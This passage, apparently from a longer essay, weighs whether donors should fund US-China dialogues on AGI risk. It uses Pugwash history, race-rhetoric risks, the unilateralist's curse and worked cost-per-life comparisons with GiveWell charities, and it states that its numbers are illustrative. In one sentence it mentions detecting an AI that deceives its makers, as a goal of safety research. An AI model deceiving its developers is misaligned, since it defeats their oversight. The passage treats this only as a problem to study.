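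That is tiny compared with government diplomacy. In 2024 Congress gave the US State Department about $9 billion for diplomatic operations, more than 2,000 times as much. But most of this money pays for embassies, visas and security guards. A large official budget also doesn't make unofficial talks unnecessary, since their purpose is to let people say things that officials can't. The ratio mainly shows that a donor can't replace official diplomacy.

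Donors would benefit more from knowing whether good projects go unfunded for lack of money, and the evidence on this conflicts. The nuclear consortium turned away more than 97% of its applicants, although some of their projects may not have been worth funding. But the Founders Pledge fund held about $7.5 million in December 2025, more than four times what it had granted that year. Much of that money had arrived late in the year, and the fund planned to spend most of it soon. Still, a fund with unspent money may lack good projects or the staff to find them, in which case another donation achieves little at first.

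Pugwash was short of money. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, notes in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019) that its American branch wanted $50,000 for 1963, worth something like $500,000 today, and got by on about half that in most years. He was impressed that such a small sum might have influenced treaties between superpowers, but found it hard to imagine an influential series of conferences struggling to raise $500,000 a year in 2019. Pugwash also gave scientists their first real chance to talk, an advantage a new AI dialogue would lack because there have already been twelve.

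### Talk of a race may start one

Some of this work could make relations worse. A friend warned Tomasik that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might take it seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time for safety research.

Tomasik found support for this in a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the dangers of an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They agreed that the military wouldn't try to prevent advanced AI, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. The belief that AI would be powerful was enough to make them think in terms of a race, even in a discussion about its dangers and without any news of Chinese progress.

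Tomasik still leaned towards speaking openly, for several reasons:

- The idea of super-powerful AI was already in popular films, so silence would hide little.
- Governments can't design verification for a technology they don't understand.
- If they thought about the problem decades ahead, they would have time to negotiate and less reason to panic.
- The danger of a race is a more persuasive argument for cooperation than a general wish for peace.
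- Few analysts of ordinary arms races seemed to worry about discussing them, although he admitted that the worried ones might be keeping quiet.

If silence did prove wiser, he suggested, charities could promote cooperation for other reasons and leave AI out of it.

The first reason is much stronger now that presidents discuss superintelligence in public. The third is weaker, because governments may no longer have decades. A charity's claims about a particular rival probably matter more than whether it mentions the race at all. For example, a report claiming that China has secretly decided to build AGI by 2029 could do great harm if wrong, and some harm even if right.

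Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined this danger in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks* (2018). They distinguish the risks of talking about a race from those of an actual race and those of somebody winning it. They argue that talk alone can do damage because it makes careful debate about governing AI look like a delay the country can't risk, and because it can help bring about a race. They ask researchers to challenge such talk and to describe AI as a shared opportunity. The argument is persuasive but mostly conceptual. Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work on how technology companies spread the story of a race with China is better evidence that rhetoric affects policy, though it also suggests that a small charity's choice of words matters much less than an industry's lobbying.

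### Leaks, one-sided restraint and show

A dialogue on AI safety can leak capability research, because the two kinds of research overlap. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* therefore recommends subjects that reveal little about how to build stronger systems, such as detecting when an AI behaves abnormally. Spies also attend, and one person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's security ministry. Founders Pledge isn't very worried about this, since spies can quickly pass a reassuring message to their country's leaders. But spies can also pass on exaggerated claims about the other country's AI, which would make those leaders more fearful.

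Joint statements may also restrain only the more careful side. If scientists from both countries called on developers to stop at certain red lines, American companies that ignored the call would face questions from journalists and their own staff, while a Chinese military laboratory would not. The reverse could happen if Chinese companies followed a hint from their government and American companies cited competition as an excuse. Official promises can have this weakness too. Kimmel's example is a 2015 agreement in which both governments renounced hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. It soon failed, partly because neither trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended.

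Governments can also try to use dialogues for propaganda, as the Soviet government hoped to do with Pugwash. It tried, with mixed success, to control what its delegates did. An official in the Reagan administration called Pugwash people "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Yet Soviet interest in the meetings may have helped arguments against missile defence reach the Soviet leadership, so a government's interest in a dialogue isn't enough reason for a donor to reject it.

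Today there is suspicion on the Chinese side too. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials recommend the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may win over a sceptical senator, but it may also make officials in Beijing more suspicious of the talks.

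### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse, a term from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, affects donors as well as AI developers. When many donors could fund a risky report or an ill-judged dialogue, it can go ahead even if only the most optimistic of them agrees to pay for it.

Suppose a report on China's AI plans would do harm, with a true value of −1. Several donors independently estimate its value, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each donor then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the report would do good. With five donors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and pays for the report is 58%. With ten donors it is 82%, even though each donor's chance of error is the same.

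If the five donors instead funded the report only when a majority voted for it, the chance would fall to 3%. A good project with a true value of +1 would still pass 97% of the time. Voting works this well only if the donors make independent mistakes, and donors who read the same newsletters and consult the same three experts will tend to make the same mistakes.

Donors can protect themselves without a formal vote by sharing their estimates before deciding, or by asking why others who could have funded the project turned it down. They can also begin with something reversible, such as a private briefing instead of a public report. Founders Pledge found that coordination between dialogues was ad hoc and very limited. *The National Academies' Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* describes a forum for coordination that Founders Pledge has since helped to create. Such bodies shouldn't give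 every member a veto, because the most pessimistic member would then decide and useful work would be lost.

### Questions to ask an applicant

- Which decision could this project change, and which officials make it? "Building trust" is not a sufficient answer.
- How will the results reach those officials in both countries? Founders Pledge advises against funding dialogues that have no connection to policymaking.
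- Which existing dialogues or research groups cover the same subject, and what would happen to this work without the grant?
- Could the work affect decisions before AGI arrives, on the donor's own view of when that will be?
- Which subjects are off limits, and who checks what participants reveal and what they are told?
- If both sides do what the project recommends, which of them gives up more, and how would anyone know if one side cheated?
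- How would a hostile newspaper in Washington or Beijing describe the project and its funders? Pugwash's first sponsor, the businessman Cyrus Eaton, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, and opponents used his links with Moscow to attack the scientists.
- Who has advised against the project or declined to fund it, and may the donor speak to them?
- What result within two years would persuade the applicant to stop?

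## Weighing the effect when comparing charities

An applicant who answers all those questions well may still be a worse choice than a charity that hands out mosquito nets. To compare the two, a donor needs to estimate an effect that might appear years later, in other people's decisions. Charity evaluators have argued since at least 2013 about whether such estimates are worth making.

### Karnofsky's case and the replies

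In the GiveWell post on flow-through effects, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky said he expected such effects to be good on the whole, because life had improved on nearly every measure since the Industrial Revolution and many fears about new technology hadn't come true. He saw catastrophic risks such as nuclear war and climate change as one of the best counterarguments. He accepted that the world might be safer if economic development had never begun, but thought that now that it had, "a faster rate seems safer than a slower rate". That view is harder to defend for AGI, because in most of the race models competitors gain speed by giving up safety.

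Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied in the comments that indirect effects needn't change a donor's ranking. If one project does ten times as much direct good as another, its indirect effects will probably be about ten times as large. The ranking changes only if the projects differ in what he called the flow-through ratio, the indirect good per unit of direct good. Diplomacy is an extreme case, since the direct benefit of a conference is a few days of conversation and almost all its value is indirect. The philosopher Toby Ord added that showing indirect effects are good falls far short of showing they are large.

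Karnofsky answered Beckstead with an example. A donor has a 10% chance of solving an easy problem, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving a hard one, which would save a million. Counting direct effects only, the hard problem is better, because it saves 1,000 lives in expectation and the easy one saves 100. But Karnofsky concluded that the easy problem would be about ten times better if each person saved had a 1% chance of trying to solve the other problem, with the same odds as the donor.

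His arithmetic seems to be wrong. Ten of the 1,000 survivors would try the hard problem, and together they would have about a 1% chance of solving it. But they survive only if the donor solves the easy problem, and the donor has a 10% chance of doing that. The indirect benefit is therefore 1,000 expected lives, which makes the total for the easy problem 1,100, nearly the same as the 1,000 for the hard one. Beckstead doubted that many real problems were like this. He later allowed that the example might fit cases where success is all or nothing and changes the world, and preventing an AGI catastrophe is such a case.

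That August the two men discussed the question again on a call with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Robert Wiblin. According to the transcript, *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), one participant suggested that GiveWell study how lower infant mortality would change a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years, instead of refining its estimate of deaths prevented per dollar. Karnofsky agreed that such questions were very important but doubted that research would get far with them. He wanted to be confident that one cause was at least 1.5 times better than another, and with questions about the far future he usually couldn't be. He cared little whether a rough calculation put the difference at 10 or 1,000 times. Wiblin also expected such research to produce few concrete recommendations, but he wanted somebody to try it publicly because a success could be very valuable.

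Shulman (2013), in *what proxies to use for flow through*, listed measures a researcher could use. Those for peace and cooperation include the number of nuclear weapons, the frequency of military alerts, trade between states, and skilled forecasters' estimates of the chance of a major conflict. He noted that higher incomes tend to go with less conflict and violence. But general technological progress, which makes people richer, also brings dangerous technologies sooner, and he called its net effect ambiguous. He also warned that pushing up a measure can break its link with the outcome. For example, a donor who pays for more meetings between Americans and Chinese will get more meetings, but may not make war less likely.

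Donors can also choose causes that look good on most assumptions. *Five Ways to Handle Flow-Through Effects* gives international cooperation as an example of work that is unlikely to do net harm, though it may well achieve nothing. Tomasik also favoured such work in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he argued that indirect effects shrink the apparent gaps between charities. If one charity does 100 units of direct good and another does 1, but each also does 50 units of indirect good, the first is only about three times as good as the second, rather than a hundred times. But donors choose between particular grants, some of which may do harm even if the cause is good on the whole.

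### Cluelessness

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad, a problem known as cluelessness. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless version of this problem from a serious one.

In the harmless version, someone helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and so changes history. Greaves argues that these effects don't fade with time and probably don't cancel out in practice. They do cancel out in the calculation, because for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally probable one in which not helping her does. A person deciding whether to help can therefore ignore both.

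The problem is serious when there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is mosquito nets, which save children's lives and so affect the size of the population. There are reasonable arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few, and the effects of a change in population could be larger than the benefit to the children themselves. Here a donor can't assume that the good and bad effects are equally likely, because the arguments for each are of different kinds.

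Grants that affect relations between states have the same problem. A dialogue may correct a false belief about the rival's AI programme, or it may reveal something true and alarming. A commenter on *Five Ways* suggested treating effects as zero when it is completely unknown whether they are good or bad. By Greaves's reasoning, that works in the old lady example but not for the dialogue.

Greaves considers whether a person in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of one. Under a permissive rule, a donor may choose any option unless some other option is better under every probability in the range. Under a strict rule, a donor may choose an option only if no other option is better under any of them. The strict rule can forbid every option, including doing nothing, so it isn't much help in making a decision. Greaves also allows that using a range may be unnecessary, and that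 people may do better to act on their best guess.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. If so, the problem affects every charity and gives donors no obvious reason to prefer nets to diplomacy or the reverse. Greaves has since suggested concentrating on work that aims at the long run from the start. Diplomacy about AGI fits that description, but it may not have the good effect it aims at.

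### A worked example

A donor who is willing to settle on best guesses can estimate the benefit of a grant by multiplying three numbers:

probability that state rivalry shapes AGI × fall in the probability of catastrophe if hostility halved × share of that halving the grant achieves, net of harm

Suppose the grant is $1 million for dialogues between American and Chinese experts. All the inputs below are invented to illustrate the method.

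- There is a 50% chance that rivalry between states shapes how AGI is built.
- If it does, halving hostility would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 8%.
- The grant has a 5% chance of achieving 0.1% of that halving and a 2% chance of doing the same amount of harm. The net share is 0.00005 − 0.00002, or 0.00003.

The result is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.00003, so the grant lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3 in 10 million. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the grant saves 2,400 expected lives, at about $420 each. If the chance of harm is 6% instead of 2%, the net share becomes −0.00001 and the grant causes 800 expected deaths.

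| Change to the example | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2,400 | $420 |
| Rivalry is certain to shape AGI | 4,800 | $210 |
| Halving hostility lowers the risk by only 0.2 points | 240 | $4,200 |
| A catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity | 240 | $4,200 |
| The chance of helping is 2.5% | 400 | $2,500 |
| The chance of harm is 4% | 800 | $1,250 |
| The chance of harm is 6% | −800 | None saved |

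The result depends more on the effect of halving hostility than on the much-debated chance that rivalry shapes AGI. Even if rivalry were certain to shape AGI, the result would only double, whereas the effect of halving hostility could be a tenth of the figure in the example, or zero. The race models can't narrow that range.

But the balance between help and harm matters most, because it is the only factor that makes the result negative here. It is also the difference between two small numbers, so a modest error in either has a large effect. Halving the chance of helping, for example, reduces the benefit by five sixths. Donors can't tell from the historical record whether a particular dialogue has a 2% or a 6% chance of doing harm, because the known cases are mostly successes that somebody wanted to write about, and nobody has counted the failures.

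The guesses imply that each $1 million achieves 0.00003 of a halving. If the effects simply add up, spending about $33 billion on dialogues would halve the hostility between the United States and China. Congress gives the State Department more than that for diplomatic operations over four years. The estimate seems optimistic, although the first few dialogues on a subject probably do more good than the thousandth.

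Suppose the donor thinks the true chance of harm is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. Funding the dialogue is then worth 800 lives in expectation. If the donor could learn the true figure first, and would buy mosquito nets instead if it is 6%, the expected value would rise to about 1,300 lives, assuming that $1 million spent on nets saves about 220. On these numbers, reliable evidence about how dialogues go wrong would be worth spending a good deal on. Karnofsky's doubt applies here too, since the research might not produce an answer anyone trusts.

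### Small chances of a vast loss

If the estimate is right, 10,000 such grants, costing $10 billion, would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. The outcome would very probably be the same with or without the grants. If no catastrophe happened, the donor couldn't tell whether the money had helped, and could keep overestimating the effect of such grants indefinitely.

GiveWell can catch some of its mistakes. It now compares what it expected from some completed grants with what happened, according to its *Podcast Episode 29*. To check past mosquito net distributions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it used several independent sources of data and paid for interviews.

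Small probabilities aren't always this hard to deal with. In *Giving Tuesday*, Zvi (2026) quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving on the Jones Act, which requires ships that carry goods between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and mostly American-crewed. Some of the foundation's teams look for 1,000 units of benefit per dollar spent. Matthews calculates that these teams would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the act ten years early. This implies that early repeal is worth 170 billion units, which economists can check against shipping data. Nobody can measure the 1% directly, but it is over 30,000 times as large as 3 in 10 million, and a clumsy campaign for repeal is unlikely to do nearly as much harm as repeal is expected to do good.

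Some donors would also count the people who will never be born if humanity dies out. If that makes the loss 100 times as large, the example grant saves a life for about $4. But with a 6% chance of harm, the expected result is 80,000 lives lost instead of 800. Counting future people therefore makes it more important to know whether the grant does more good than harm, but no easier to find out. It also makes almost any project that claims to affect AGI look better than mosquito nets, which is a reason to distrust the calculation.

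The size of that future is uncertain. If every century brought a 20% risk of extinction, surviving this one would gain humanity about four centuries on average, not millions of years. Mosquito nets could also have lasting effects. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden explore how changes in today's population might affect the population far into the future. A donor who counts benefits to distant generations when evaluating diplomacy should also count the descendants of children whom nets save.

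### Discounting weak estimates

Donors can reduce a weak estimate according to how little they trust it. *Five Ways* does this for mosquito nets with made-up numbers. The short-term benefit is 1 and the medium-term benefit is 10. The long-term effect is +100 if economic development is good for the world and −100 if it is bad, which averages +20 for someone 60% sure it is good. The medium-term figure is a tenth as trustworthy as the short-term one, and the long-term figure is a twentieth as trustworthy. The total is therefore 1 + 10/10 + 20/20, or 3, instead of the unweighted 31. This stops the most speculative effect from dominating, but the weights are arbitrary.

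A better method starts with what similar grants usually achieve. Suppose the donor believes that the true effects of $1 million grants for dialogues follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 300 lives. The estimate of 2,400 lives has a standard error of 3,000, so the donor should give it a weight of 300² / (300² + 3,000²), or about 1%. That leaves about 24 expected lives, at roughly $42,000 each.

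If the donor instead thinks that the effects of dialogues vary more, with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, the weight is 10% and the grant saves 240 expected lives. So the answer depends largely on whether a few dialogues do enormous good. If they do, a bell curve may be the wrong shape, because it gives very large successes almost no probability. The right discount would then be smaller. The donor should also avoid discounting twice, since a 5% chance of success estimated from the record of past dialogues already allows for some of this uncertainty.

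### Comparison with health and anti-poverty charities

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates that saving a life in 2022–2024 cost an average of $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 with payments that encourage childhood vaccination and $5,500 with mosquito nets. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes an August 2026 grant of $276 million for nets in the DRC, which should prevent about 67,000 deaths at roughly $4,100 each. These estimates are in line with GiveWell's 2025 reporting year, when it directed $427 million to programmes it expects to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life (GiveWell, 2026).

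At $3,500 to $5,500 a life, $1 million saves about 180 to 290 people. The dialogue grant looks about ten times better than that before discounting, roughly equal after a 90% discount and about ten times worse after a 99% discount. The health figures are uncertain too, but they are very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 100.

A small donor should also consider what other funders will do. GiveWell thinks half of the 92 million nets in the DRC grant would have reached people anyway, and its estimate allows for that. Coefficient Giving paid $212 million of the cost. On 30 November, Reid (2026) announced much more in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, bringing the foundation's commitments for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. If that money pays for the best opportunities, another donation will have to go to less effective ones. But even if the cost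 of saving a life doubled, $1 million would save around 110 people, more than four times as many as the dialogue grant would after a 99% discount.

Health and anti-poverty charities might also increase or reduce international hostility. In 1959 Soviet doctors gave millions of people a polio vaccine developed by an American, Albert Sabin. Despite this cooperation, the two countries came close to nuclear war over Cuba three years later. In 2012 Russia expelled the US government's aid agency, whose programmes there included work on tuberculosis, and accused it of trying to influence elections. A charity that gives out vitamin A in Africa probably has almost no effect on relations between the US and China.

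These charities could affect the speed of AI development through economic growth. Richer countries buy more computing and train more researchers, which could bring AGI sooner, but they may also be better at regulating it. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is small either way. If a $1 million health grant eventually adds $1 million a year to a world economy of over $100 trillion, it increases output by about one part in 100 million. Even if doubling the world economy changed the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the grant would change it by only about one in a billion, or 8 expected lives. That is far fewer than the 180 to 290 lives that the same grant saves directly. A charity that trains AI engineers would need a separate estimate.

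### Safety research and Tomasik's ranking

To match a good health charity, $1 million of safety research has to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 3 in 100 million (220 lives divided by 8 billion). To match the dialogue grant before any discount, it has to lower the chance by 3 in 10 million. A $1 billion research programme would therefore need to reduce the risk by about 0.003 percentage points in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

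Neither target seems demanding, but that may only show how easily we accept small numbers when 8 billion lives are at stake. Nobody has measured how much a safety grant reduces the risk. Research can also do harm, by making AI more useful sooner or by making governments more willing to deploy it. But the value of research, unlike that of diplomacy, doesn't depend on the chance that state rivalry shapes AGI. A reliable way to detect that an AI is deceiving its makers would be useful whether they were competing with a foreign government or a domestic company.

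Tomasik suspected that direct research like that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a higher expected value than promoting international cooperation. He thought cooperation could still be a good choice for donors who didn't want to fund MIRI, because it was more mainstream. He also wondered whether GiveWell would study cooperation as a cause in its own right, apart from its indirect link to catastrophic risks. He gave no numbers, so his ranking is an informed guess.

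In 2013 MIRI worked mainly on the mathematics of alignment, but by 2025 some of its staff were drafting a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. So a donor who follows Tomasik's ranking today should apply it to the kind of work he meant, not to the organisation. His general preference for research still seems reasonable, because alignment research depends less on what governments do. But technical research on verifying agreements, such as confirming what a chip is computing, could be as good a choice, because it might also help governments agree.

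### When to count the effect

A donor should count the effect in full when a project's main purpose is to change relations between states or make an agreement possible, because without it there would be almost nothing to evaluate. Before funding the project, the donor should repeat the calculation with the least favourable numbers that still seem plausible. The example grant fails this test for anyone who can't rule out a 6% chance of harm. A more private version of the dialogue, with a narrower agenda, might pass. The discounted benefit should also exceed the 180 to 290 lives that the money would save if given to a good health charity.

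The effect works best as a tie-breaker when two charities do similar amounts of direct good and one seems likely to improve relations. For example, two charities might track new diseases equally well, but one runs its laboratories jointly with American and Chinese scientists. A donor could reasonably choose that one, as long as the shared laboratories don't arouse suspicion. But it wouldn't be worth giving up half of the direct benefit for a possible improvement in relations. GiveWell's estimates for its top charities differ by a factor of about 1.6, and an unmeasured effect on diplomacy shouldn't outweigh a gap larger than that.

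For most other charities, including those that provide bed nets, vitamins or vaccines, the donor should leave the effect out. The connection to AGI involves too many steps, and even a generous estimate of the effect is small compared with the direct benefit. The same standard should apply to good and bad effects. A donor who ignores the possibility that vaccines speed up AI by making countries richer shouldn't credit a scholarship charity with promoting peace.
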